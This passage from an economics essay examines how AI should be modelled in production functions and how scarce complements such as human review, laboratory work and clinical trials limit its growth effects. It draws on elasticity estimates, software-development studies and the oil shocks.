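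If each machine becomes ten times as productive instead, the gain lasts. But at σ = 0.3, labor already limited output, so building more machines adds almost nothing to the first table's 1.2. In the research row, ideas raise the productivity of both inputs. Korinek and colleagues assume that ideas raise only labor's productivity, which makes the long-run gain 2.2 times at any σ.

All of this keeps the tenfold workforce fixed once it arrives. If society can also buy more AI workers with its savings, labor and capital grow together and neither runs short. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, explain the argument for explosive growth this way, since automation replaces labor with capital and so removes the diminishing returns that come from a fixed number of workers. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth would exceed 30% a year, without any technological progress,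 if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

At $15,000 per AI worker, a saving rate of 20% is enough, which is in line with what Western countries have saved historically.

### A million new workers

The calculation depends on AI workers being able to do whatever people do. Moll and Imas say that AI is different from adding a million new workers to the economy, and two of their conditions for explosive growth suggest why. New human workers could take almost any kind of job. For AI to produce explosive growth, automation has to spread quickly across the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates rather than on messy jobs, services they want from other people, or scarce physical inputs.

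Whether AI counts as labor, capital or technology hardly matters when the number of AI workers is small, but it does when the number is large. Adding a million workers would expand the American workforce by 0.6%. At a labor share of 0.65, this would raise output by about 0.4% whether the workers were people or machines, as long as they were equally productive in the jobs they took.

Suppose nine AI workers arrive for every human one, but they can do only thinking tasks, which account for half of what firms pay for labor. All the people move to the other tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of task is 0.3, output rises to 1.5 times its original level while capital is fixed and 2.7 times once capital has adjusted. Nine new human workers for every existing one would have raised it to 1.6 times and 10 times. Because AI can do only some tasks, output is slightly lower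 at first than it would be with human newcomers, and nearly three quarters lower in the long run.

Moll and Imas also ask who would buy the extra output. Immigrants spend their wages, but an AI worker's pay goes to its owner, so the effect on demand depends on what the owner does with the money. A single wave of immigrants raises output once, and growth then returns to its old rate. AI workers could raise growth for longer because their output can pay for more AI workers.

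### What decides the choice

One way to classify an input is by whether many people can use it at the same time. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and any number of data centers can run the same file at once. Economists call this property non-rivalry, and it distinguishes ideas from machines. A chip is rival because it can't serve one customer while it is serving another. Doubling an economy's output would require twice as many workers, machines and chips, but we could keep using the same weights.

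Investment can build up both chips and weights, unlike the number of people. They differ in how they lose value, and *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* makes this its main subject. It treats a trained model as an asset whose stock changes by

change per year = new capability from computing and data − δ × existing stock

where δ is the depreciation rate. The model never wears out, but customers pay for how good it is compared with its rivals, so it loses value whenever a rival improves. The paper calls this the Red Queen effect, because a firm has to keep investing just to stay where it is. It also notes that models are only partly excludable. A developer can charge for access, but a competitor may steal the weights or train its own model on the original's answers.

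A high depreciation rate, δ, greatly reduces the capital stock that a given amount of investment can maintain. Spending $100 billion a year maintains a stock of $2 trillion if 5% of it wears out each year, but only $200 billion if half does. A high δ also raises the return that each dollar of capital has to earn. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors want 6.5% after depreciation of 5%, so ordinary capital has to earn 11.5% a year. Capital that loses half its value every year would have to earn 56.5%. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* uses this to question the fear, which it links to the economist Thomas Piketty, that income from capital will eventually dwarf wages. For that to happen, capital would have to keep earning more than depreciation plus the return savers require, however much capital there was. Fast progress makes this harder because it raises depreciation by making last year's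 AI obsolete.

This kind of depreciation belongs in an estimate of a company's profit, but not in an estimate of what intelligence adds to the whole economy. When a rival releases a better model, the old model's owner loses money, but the old model can still do everything it did before.

National statistics can't settle whether AI counts as labor, capital or technology. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), companies often record the cost of training large models and refining datasets as a current expense rather than an investment. The statistics then count the data center as capital but leave out much of the spending on models and datasets, so a capital share calculated from them omits part of AI.

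### Who receives the income

Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, labor receives the same share of income however many AI workers there are, which can mislead. With the tenfold workforce and σ = 1, "labor" would still earn 65% of all income, but nine in ten workers would be AI, so people would earn 6.5% and the owners of AI 58.5%. Until capital caught up, each person's wage would also fall to 45% of its old level. The labor formula can be used to estimate total output, but estimating wages requires separating people from AI workers.

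Korinek and colleagues combine the approaches in a model where AI either automates a piece of work, which moves it from labor to capital, or helps a worker do it, which leaves it with labor. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI does 12% of the work that labor used to do and cuts the cost of that work by about 36%. Productivity across the economy rises by about 3%, and to a first approximation the gain is the same whether AI automates the work or assists with it.

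The supply of capital then determines who gains. If investors will provide any amount at the old rate of return, wages end up about 5.5% higher than they would be without AI. In the paper's baseline, the supply of capital is limited, so the cost of renting it rises by 4.6% and wages end up 1.9% higher. In the long run, the supply of capital grows and most of the gain goes to workers. That result depends on people still having tasks that machines can't do, which is why the paper's projections stop at 2030.

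RAND makes a related distinction between a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", in which it can replace them completely. RAND intends the Agent World results as an upper bound on the economic gains, because it assumes that autonomous AI is safe and reliable, which nobody has yet shown.

### Testing a mixed answer

These considerations suggest splitting AI up, with weights as technology, chips as capital, and the tasks AI does as labor. For the tasks that AI can do, the simplest version is

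cognitive work = people + copies per chip × chips

The number of AI workers a chip can run depends on the model's weights. Suppose a million chips each run ten AI workers. Doubling the number of chips gives twenty million workers and costs as much as the first million chips did. New weights that run twice as efficiently also give twenty million workers, and they double the output of any other chip that runs them. The two changes look identical in the production function, but they differ in cost and in how many people benefit.

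Growth in the AI industry fits this division. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites estimates by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. Spending multiplied by about 2.4 each year and output by about 21. The remaining factor of nearly nine must have come from cheaper chips and better models, so counting only spending on chips would miss most of the growth.

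The split also has problems. Weights are not a free public technology while their owners can charge for access, so their benefits may spread slowly or stay with one firm. Weights also need chips to run, so a chip shortage limits everyone who has a copy. A better model can often do tasks that its predecessor could not. In the formula, that means applying the equation to more tasks, which a higher number of copies per chip can't represent.

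Yango's own model separates AI capital from ordinary capital but keeps AI as a single stock. He finds that increasing this stock lowers wages only if AI substitutes for labor much more easily than standard estimates suggest. Korinek and colleagues don't separate AI hardware from other capital. An estimate that used the full split would need separate figures for the weights, including how fast research improves them, and these would fit naturally into Coey's separate stocks of ideas.

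However economists divide AI among labor, capital and technology, they should count each improvement only once. If better weights turn a million AI workers into ten million, that gain belongs in the number of workers. Counting it again as a tenfold rise in technology would imply that the weights raised the output of every farm and hospital tenfold, including those that have never used AI.

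## Estimating how replaceable the other inputs are

The limit that other inputs set on AI depends heavily on σ. If nobody changed jobs, unlimited cognitive work would multiply GDP by only 1.19 at σ = 0.3 but by 38 at σ = 0.9. Economists can't observe σ directly, so they have usually inferred it from how firms respond to prices. The spread of AI tools now also lets them see how output changes when some kinds of thinking become cheap.

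### Estimates for the whole economy

Most estimates concern capital and labor. If firms add each input until the last unit earns just what it costs, a CES production function implies

ln(capital ÷ labor) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ rent)

where rent is the cost of using a machine for a year. Economists compare places or periods with different wages and see how the amount of machinery differs. If wages are 10% higher relative to rents in one region, and firms there use 5% more machinery per worker, σ is about 0.5.

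But wages rarely change on their own. An invention that makes workers more productive raises their wages and also changes how many machines they need. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that economists can't separate σ from such changes using one economy's history of prices and quantities unless they assume something about how technology behaves. Estimates of σ therefore depend heavily on the method.

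Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but they attribute most of that to flaws in the studies. One flaw is publication bias: researchers who get a negative σ by chance are likely to discard it because it makes no sense, while an estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible. Some studies also compare countries, which differ in much more than their wages, and others use only firms' choice of labor and ignore the matching condition for capital. After correcting for these problems, Gechert and colleagues find a mean of 0.3.

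Jones and Tonetti compare this with two recent estimates for the United States. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) found values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young (2025) found 0.4 to 0.5. All are below 1, so capital and labor are complements, but the GDP gain from unlimited cognitive work would still range from 19% at a value of 0.3 to 160% at 0.7.

The formula needs σ among tasks, but these studies measure something slightly different. When machines become cheaper relative to workers, firms do more of the tasks that machines already perform and also automate some new ones. Suppose a 10% fall in the relative price of machines leads firms to use 5% more machinery per worker, with 3 percentage points going to tasks already automated and 2 to newly automated ones. An economist who sees only the total will report 0.5, although σ among tasks is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the capital–labor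 estimates as an upper bound and use 0.3 as their baseline.

The bound doesn't show how far below it the true value lies. If 0.3 is right for capital and labor, σ among tasks should be lower still, and Jones and Tonetti's baseline overstates the gains from AI. If 0.7 is right, their baseline could understate them. The estimates also average over the whole economy, while the effect of AI depends on how easily firms can substitute between tasks done by thinking and other tasks. That may be easier or harder than substituting between the typical worker and the typical machine.

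### The income-share test

A simpler test uses the effect behind Baumol's cost disease, in which an input that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending if σ is below 1. In a CES function, if the input's price relative to everything else changes by some factor, then

spending on the input ÷ spending on everything else changes by (that factor)^(1 − σ)

If the price halves, the spending ratio falls by 38% at σ = 0.3, stays the same at σ = 1, and doubles at σ = 2.

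Jones and Tonetti apply the test to computers. The share of American private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s dot-com boom, but has since fallen to 3.0%. In his talks, Jones attributes this to weak links, with falling prices outweighing the spread of computers.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret than its direction. Suppose the relative price of computing fell by 20% a year for 25 years. At σ = 0.3, with no change in what people used computers for, computers' share of income would have dropped from 4.3% to about 0.1%. A fall to only 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.93. The smaller fall would probably reflect new uses for computers, which added spending. The test therefore counts newly automated tasks as substitution, the same bias as in the capital–labor estimates. Because new uses push the share up, a falling share is good evidence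 that σ is below 1, while a rising share is much weaker evidence that σ is above 1.

The share paid for AI is rising, because AI developers' revenue has grown even as prices have fallen. Yango cites American figures showing that each year spending on computing for AI multiplied by about 2.4 while the price of a unit of output fell to about a ninth. With those figures, the formula gives a σ of about 1.4, which would make AI a substitute for everything else and remove the limit on its contribution. But the same calculation in the late 1990s would have put σ above 1 for computers, shortly before their share began to fall.

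Adoption can produce this result even when σ is low. At σ = 0.3, halving the price cuts each existing user's spending by 38%, but if the number of users triples at the same time, total spending rises by 85%. Rising capability has a similar effect. When a new model can do a task that no earlier model could, users start paying for something they couldn't buy before, and a quality-adjusted price index counts this as a fall in price.

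Following a single company removes part of the problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that gave its developers unlimited use of AI coding tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, AI's share of the combined cost rose from 0.3% to about 5%. But the company introduced the tool in July 2025, and developers then moved more and more of their work onto it. Because their use was unlimited, they also had little reason to weigh the price of a token against its value, as the test assumes buyers do. A cleaner test would follow spending on a fixed list of tasks, by people who already used AI for them, while the price fell.

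### From written code to used software

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks directly, because online platforms record each stage of the work. A developer writes lines of code in files and groups related changes into a commit. The developer then submits one or more commits as a pull request, so that colleagues can review the changes before they join the shared code. As pull requests accumulate in a project, the developer occasionally packages it as a release that others can install.

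Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured AI's effect at each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and supervised agents edit files and run tests as the developer watches. The last column adds the effect of agents that work alone on an assigned task.

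| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks most between lines and files, and again between pull requests and projects. It shrinks further after release. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose sharply on some and little on others, but total use of new apps in their first three months rose on none of them, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, in which case AI has added little of value. Or good apps may take longer to find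 users than to build, in which case the scarce input is people's attention. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which from their data.

The developers chose when to adopt, and may have done so because they were about to be busy. To check for this activity bias, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software, raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for supervised agents. Activity bias therefore probably explains only a small part of the gain. The averages also overstate the gain from AI because they give every developer equal weight. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, who write most of the code.

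Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. In their model, if human effort stays the same and the stage below produces A times as much, a stage produces

(θ × A^r + 1 − θ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

times as much as before. θ measures how heavily the stage depends on the one below, and it does the job of the cost share in the earlier formula. Autocomplete gives the clearest test, because it helps only with writing lines and people do everything after that. The next table assumes the same θ at every stage, chooses it so that the last stage matches the measured 10%, and calculates the stages between.

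| Stage | Measured | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code (starting point) | +228% | +228% | +228% | +228% |
| Files changed | +51% | +57% | +87% | +105% |
| Commits | +36% | +32% | +45% | +55% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +21% | +26% | +30% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +14% | +16% | +17% |
| Releases (matched) | +10% | +10% | +10% | +10% |

A σ of 0.25 fits best, although none of the three values explains why pull requests rose so little. At that value, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only 10.6%. Autocomplete has already produced nearly all of that gain, so a much better version would be worth almost nothing to these developers. A tool that halved the work of reviewing and releasing could be worth a lot.

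The estimate of σ is less certain than the fit suggests, because it depends on the number of lines, the least reliable measure in the table. Coding agents tend to write longer code for the same job, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, and autocomplete may do so too. If the real gain in code were 80% instead of 228%, σ = 1 would predict gains of 51%, 33%, 22%, 15% and 10% at the later stages, which fits as well as σ = 0.25 does in the table. Other values of σ could also fit if θ differed between stages. The shrinking gains are strong evidence that people limit what AI adds to software, but weak evidence for any particular σ.

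Two other simplifications bias the estimate in opposite directions. The model holds human effort at each stage fixed, but developers who type less can spend more time reviewing. The extra review increases releases and makes σ look higher than it is. Releases come later than code, so some of the gain in releases may have arrived after the study ended, which would make σ look too low.

### What happened to code review

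He and colleagues show a bottleneck forming inside one company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Much of that rise could have happened without AI, so they compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change among colleagues over the same months. Their main estimate was a 46% gain. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% to 18%, one of them not statistically significant, though these probably understate an effect that grows with use.

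The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total grew, about 1.7 times as many pull requests still received a written human review. That is only slightly more than the increase in reviewers, so people who were already reviewing carefully could do hardly any more of it.

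The company got past this limit by moving part of the reviewing to machines. Output grew even though careful human review remained scarce, which illustrates on a small scale the difference between σ among tasks and the capital–labor estimates. Whether machine review fully substitutes for human review depends on quality. Developers had to undo a slightly smaller share of changes than before, which is reassuring, but the figures don't count defects that nobody noticed or code that will be hard to maintain.

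The increase in spending also gives a rough estimate of the marginal return. From July 2025 to April 2026, token spending per developer rose twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose to 1.7 times their earlier level. If AI caused the whole increase in pull requests, each extra one cost about $45 in tokens, more than twice the April 2026 average of about $19. Returns to tokens were therefore diminishing, but the extra pull requests were still cheap compared with a developer's salary. The $45 excludes reviewers' time, the cost that a bottleneck raises most.

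The two studies differ on why the gain grows. Among developers who adopted Claude Code at launch, Demirer et al. found that the effect declined, leveled off, and then jumped when Anthropic released a better model, so they attribute the growth to better models. He et al. found that the gain grew as developers accumulated experience, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, its effect appeared as large as those of the real releases. If better models drive the gain, AI companies can raise it from outside the firm. If experience drives it, each firm has to build up the gain itself, and a newer model won't help much at first.

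The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to its return. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests, yet the main estimate of the gain was 46%. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program that detects AI-written code to examine over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but that this raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. Without AI, people would probably have written most of those functions themselves.

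### Firms and laboratories

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy often start from the gains of early adopters, which tend to be the firms best placed to use it. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum 2026) sets out how to test whether later gains are smaller. Returns could diminish because firms gain less as they use AI more intensively, because later adopters gain less than early ones, or because the gain levels off some years after adoption. Only the first involves a shortage of complements, which is what σ describes.

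Agyekum proposes ranking firms by the share of their payroll before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 that went to occupations whose tasks AI can do. Suppose 20% of firms in one group adopt AI and the group's average productivity rises by 1.0%, while in the next, more exposed group 30% adopt and productivity rises by 1.3%. The adopters in the first group gained 5% on average. The additional 10% of firms that adopted in the second group account for the extra 0.3 points, so they gained about 3% on average, and returns are diminishing as adoption spreads. The calculation assumes that exposure affects productivity only through AI use.

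Nobody has applied this method to real firms. Agyekum ran it on 20,000 simulated firms with diminishing returns built in and found that it would detect those returns 93% of the time. This result shows that the method can work, but it is not evidence that returns to AI diminish. The next step is to apply the method to Canadian business records.

Laboratory work requires both thinking and manual skill, so it is useful for testing whether better advice can make up for a lack of hands-on experience. Language models already beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew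 who was in which group. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This fits a low σ between advice and manual skill, but it doesn't establish one. So few people in either group finished that the trial could detect only a very large effect. The researchers estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical single task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The comparison group could also look up instructions online, so the trial measured the value of AI over a search engine. Experienced biologists might benefit more, because they can already carry out the advice, or less, because they need less of it.

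### What no study identifies

Small changes in an input provide almost no information about σ. The table shows how much output rises when the amount of AI increases and everything else stays the same, assuming that AI accounts for half of all spending on a product.

| Increase in AI | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4.5% | +4.8% | +4.9% |
| Twice as much | +21% | +33% | +41% |
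| Ten times as much | +26% | +82% | +216% |

The three columns differ enormously for a tenfold increase, but for a 10% increase they are too close for any realistic study to tell apart, because the cost share determines most of the effect. The estimates for capital and labor mostly come from modest differences in wages and prices, so applying them to unlimited intelligence assumes that the elasticity σ stays constant far outside the observed range. That assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but nobody has tested it at such extremes.

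Another unknown is how well AI replaces people within a single task. Jones and Tonetti assume perfect substitution, while Körding and Marinescu use an elasticity of 2.2. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, each piece of AI output needs a certain amount of human review. If review took six minutes instead of an hour, the same reviewers could handle ten times as much output, and if a piece needed no review, that stage would need no people. Evidence from today's tools can show how much review their output needs but not when a future model's output will need none, and the growth forecasts depend heavily on that timing.

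Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, leave the form of this relationship open. Human skill and AI might add up, or output might depend on the square root of their product, making each useless without the other. If a worker has a skill of 4 and AI help rises from 1 to 4, the combined input rises from 5 to 8 in the first case and from 2 to 4 in the second. With no AI help, it would be 4 in the first case and zero in the second. Aouad and colleagues show that extra AI help can even lower output, because workers put in less effort when AI is good and so lose skill over time or do too little when AI fails. They cite a trial in which developers learning an unfamiliar programming library with AI were not significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding. A study lasting a few months estimates σ for workers who learned their skills without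 AI, but their successors may be less able to check AI's work.

Researchers could get a better estimate by varying people and AI separately. A company could give some teams ten times as many tokens, others twice as many reviewers, and others both, while keeping the model fixed and counting finished products instead of code. The teams with only more tokens would show how quickly reviewers became the limit, and the teams with both would show whether something else was scarce. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether σ changes as AI improves, though only up to the ability of the best model available at the time.

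## Allowing time for fixed inputs to be replaced

A study that follows workers for a few months measures σ while their laboratories, rules and habits stay the same. A society can change all of these over ten years, so other inputs may limit what intelligence can achieve far less in a decade than they do today. Amodei expects that these inputs will be a heavy limit at first and that intelligence then "increasingly routes around" them, although physical laws remain absolute.

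Given time, researchers who now need live animals might learn the same things from cells in a dish, and physicists who lack data might get a bigger accelerator sooner. AI might also help to improve the clinical trial system, or improve the science enough to make trials cheaper and less necessary. Amodei calls the speed and order of these changes the key question, and offers a guess for biology. Economists have studied how quickly firms get around other scarce inputs, and have measured this for oil.

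### Why responses grow with time

In 1947 the economist Paul Samuelson borrowed a principle from the chemist Henry Le Chatelier. In its economic form, a change in an input's price has a larger effect on how much of it people buy once they can also adjust their other inputs.

Suppose an air force has to fly 100 sorties a day. It has 100 planes and 100 pilots, each plane and each pilot costs 1 a day, and σ is 0.5. Then pilots' pay falls by three quarters. With 100 planes, the air force still needs 100 pilots, so at first it hires nobody. Once it can sell planes, the cheapest way to fly 100 sorties is with 75 planes and 150 pilots, which is 50% more pilots than before. Most of the savings come sooner. The daily bill falls from 200 to 125 immediately, then to 112.5 after the planes are sold. The principle gives the direction of the later response, but its size depends on the case.

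Samuelson's LeChatelier principle covered small price changes. Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *The LeChatelier Principle*, extended it to large ones, and Dekel, Quah and Sinander showed that it holds whenever adjustment is costly, with few assumptions about the costs. Suen, Tseng and Silberberg (2000), in *The LeChatelier principle*, added that, for large changes, the input and the fixed factor must not switch between being substitutes and complements. Cheap AI could cause such a switch if it at first made laboratory technicians more valuable by proposing more experiments for them to run, and later replaced them by controlling robots.

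Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is higher than σ, the elasticity among tasks, only after firms have had time to hand new tasks to machines.

### Invention aimed at the scarce input

Firms can also invent methods that nobody has yet. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that determine which inputs inventors try to improve. The price effect draws them toward scarce inputs, which are expensive and therefore profitable to save on. The market size effect draws them toward abundant inputs, because more people will use the invention. The elasticity of substitution determines how strong each force is, and the price effect is stronger when the elasticity is below 1.

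If laboratory work accounts for 90% of the cost of a discovery and thinking for 10%, making laboratory work 10% more productive saves about nine times as much as making thinking 10% more productive.

To include such inventions in an estimate, let L be the amount of laboratory work and E its efficiency, and write

output = F(thinking, E × L)

When σ is below 1 and thinking is unlimited, output is proportional to E × L, so its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of E plus that of L. Compensating for a shortage of laboratories means raising E, so the estimate depends on how fast E can rise.

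### Energy after the oil shocks

The price of oil jumped in 1973, and American firms had to get by with expensive fuel. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, used American data from 1949 onward to measure how they did it. They combined capital and labor into one input and treated fossil fuel (oil, coal and natural gas) as the other:

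output = [(1 − γ)(A × K^α × L^(1−α))^r + γ(E × fuel)^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here K is capital, L is now labor, A is the efficiency of the two together, E is the efficiency of fuel, and γ is a weight.

In the short run, firms could hardly replace fuel at all. The share of output spent on fuel rose and fell almost in step with the price of fuel, which happens only when firms keep using nearly the same amount. Two estimation methods gave an annual σ of 0.054 and 0.005. At 0.05, doubling the relative price of fuel cuts its use relative to other inputs by only about 3% within the year.

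When σ is that low, E is almost the same as output per unit of fuel. E grew 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009. The trend turned at about the time of the first oil shock, so firms didn't wait decades to react, but the gains accumulated slowly. At 2.54% a year, E is 13% higher after five years, 29% higher after ten, and doubles after about 28. Hassler and colleagues cite other energy models that assume a σ of 0.4 to 0.5 over five to ten years, at least seven times their own annual estimates.

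While fuel efficiency (E) was rising fastest, the efficiency of capital and labor (A) grew more slowly, and Hassler and colleagues connect this to the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. Their model divides a fixed amount of research between the two. They estimate that reducing annual growth in A by 0.1 percentage points raises growth in E by about 1.4 points.

In the model, fuel's long-run share of income is about 7%, or about 14% if the tradeoff is estimated from slower movements in the data. Without invention directed at fuel, its share would eventually reach 100%. Consumption still grows by about 1.9% a year. The journal version (2021) likewise finds very little substitution in the short run and a significant amount in the long run. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), by the same economists, includes both speeds of response in a global model and again finds fairly stable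 cost shares.

They also prove that, when σ is below 1, the long-run share depends only on how much progress elsewhere researchers must give up to improve fuel efficiency, not on σ or how much fuel is left. If intelligence behaves the same way, σ matters most for the next few years, while an estimate for 30 years ahead depends more on how easily research can improve laboratories, trials and whatever else is scarce.

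The energy evidence calls for caution. An economy that moves from factories to services also uses less fuel per dollar of output, which could look like invention. Hassler and colleagues checked manufacturing alone and found a similar but less pronounced turn around 1973. Their method also counts nearly every saving as better technology, including a switch to efficient equipment that already existed, but this matters little when estimating the total response. David Popp's 2002 study provides some separate evidence from patents. It found a long-run elasticity of energy patents to energy prices of 0.35, so doubling the price would raise energy patenting by about 27%.

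Unlike the oil shock, AI could greatly increase the total amount of research. If it made the scarce input's efficiency grow by about 25% a year, ten times as fast as fuel efficiency did, that efficiency would double in three years instead of 28. But developing better laboratory methods takes laboratory work, so ten times as much thinking might speed up their development by much less than ten times.

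### Experiments that have to happen in order

Fuel was scarce because it was expensive. In science the scarce input is often time, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. If thinking between experiments takes no time, then

length of project = number of rounds × length of each test

| Change | Rounds | Length of each test | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 months | 6 years |
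| Better choices halve the rounds | 6 | 6 months | 3 years |
| A new test takes one month | 12 | 1 month | 1 year |
| Both | 6 | 1 month | 6 months |

The two improvements multiply. Choosing experiments better requires only thought, but somebody has to invent the faster test and show that it works.

Extra laboratories can also save time. Suppose each test answers yes or no, and the answer decides which test comes next. Researchers could run the first test alongside both possible second tests, finishing two rounds in the time of one using three tests. Finishing three rounds at once takes seven tests. The twelve rounds could then run as four blocks of three, which takes two years and 28 tests. Finishing all twelve at once would take 4,095 tests. The method fails when a round has to produce something physical for the next, such as a new strain of mouse.

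Some waiting can't be shortened. Finding out whether a drug is safe after five years takes five years, unless an earlier sign reliably predicts the answer. Amodei expects that research on aging, which takes decades to show results, will need such signs. He also thinks scientists must repeat experiments some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

This explains why he is open to a thousand years of biological progress in five to ten years but very skeptical of a hundred years in one, although a thousand years in ten is the same average speed. If a century of ordinary progress contains a chain of ten discoveries, each needing a one-year trial of the one before, AI could fit the chain into a decade but not into a year. More laboratories could run many other chains at the same time.

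Amodei estimates that a drug could go through the whole process in about a year. His evidence is that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks about two would have been enough. He blames much of the usual delay on drugs that barely work, because small effects require large trials. A common rule of thumb is

patients per group ≈ 16 × (spread of outcomes ÷ effect of the drug)²

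If survival times have a standard deviation of 12 months, a trial of a drug that adds 3 months needs about 256 patients in each group, and a trial of one that adds 12 months needs about 16. A more effective drug therefore makes recruiting much quicker, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a side effect that takes two years to appear. COVID vaccines were also a favorable case for fast trials, because infections were so common that the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people showed within months.

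### Reorganizing firms

The way a firm organizes work is also an input that changes slowly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that technologies such as computers and AI require heavy investment in new processes, training and business models. National accounts mostly miss this investment, so measured productivity is too low while firms are investing and too high when the investment pays off.

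Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units, and ten of them spend two years redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 90. When the ten return, the new process lets everyone produce 20% more than before, so output rises to 120. Someone who compared the firm before and during the redesign would conclude that AI lowered productivity by 10%, while comparing it during and after would give a gain of 33%. The lasting gain is 20%, before subtracting the cost of the redesign.

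Because the theory predicts low productivity at first, it could also excuse a technology that never raises productivity. To distinguish a delayed gain from no gain, an estimator can check whether firms are spending on reorganization and whether those that started earliest are becoming more productive.

### Is the list of tasks fixed?

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, which seems to leave little room for finding ways around a fixed input. They defend this choice by pointing out that when tasks are complements, a new task is another weak link and could easily reduce output. In their model, inventions are new procedures for old tasks. A firm uses the cheapest procedure, so a new one has the same effect as making machines or people better at the task. They also explored a version in which people invent new goods that require new tasks, but it was much more complex and gave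 many of the same predictions.

A fixed list of tasks still allows for ways around limits. If a test on cells replaces a test on animals, researchers still have to find out whether a drug is safe, but they have a cheaper way to do it. The main disagreement is about how fast such procedures arrive and where inventors look for them. The oil case supports Coey's objection that inventors concentrate on bottlenecks, since they did turn their attention to the scarce input. It also suggests that this shift can take decades to bring benefits and can slow progress elsewhere.

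Past automation was slow too. Jones and Tonetti estimate that concentrating workers on fewer tasks raised labor's measured productivity by about 2.5% a year between 1950 and 2023. Fuel efficiency rose at a similar rate after 1973, and neither rate is much faster than ordinary economic growth.

A July 2026 essay on the blog Bayesian Investor argues that the historical rate no longer applies. Its author thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer learning between tasks, and that the effect doesn't yet appear in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023. The author expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, including whichever of Jones's hard examples the economy needs, such as rewiring a building. On this view, σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link.

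The evidence for the date is thin. The essay relies on the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete and asserts that the pattern extends to physical work. It also cites research on robot dexterity, but a robot that can do a delicate task in a laboratory may still be too slow or expensive for a building site. The forecast has the advantage that people can check it within a few years.

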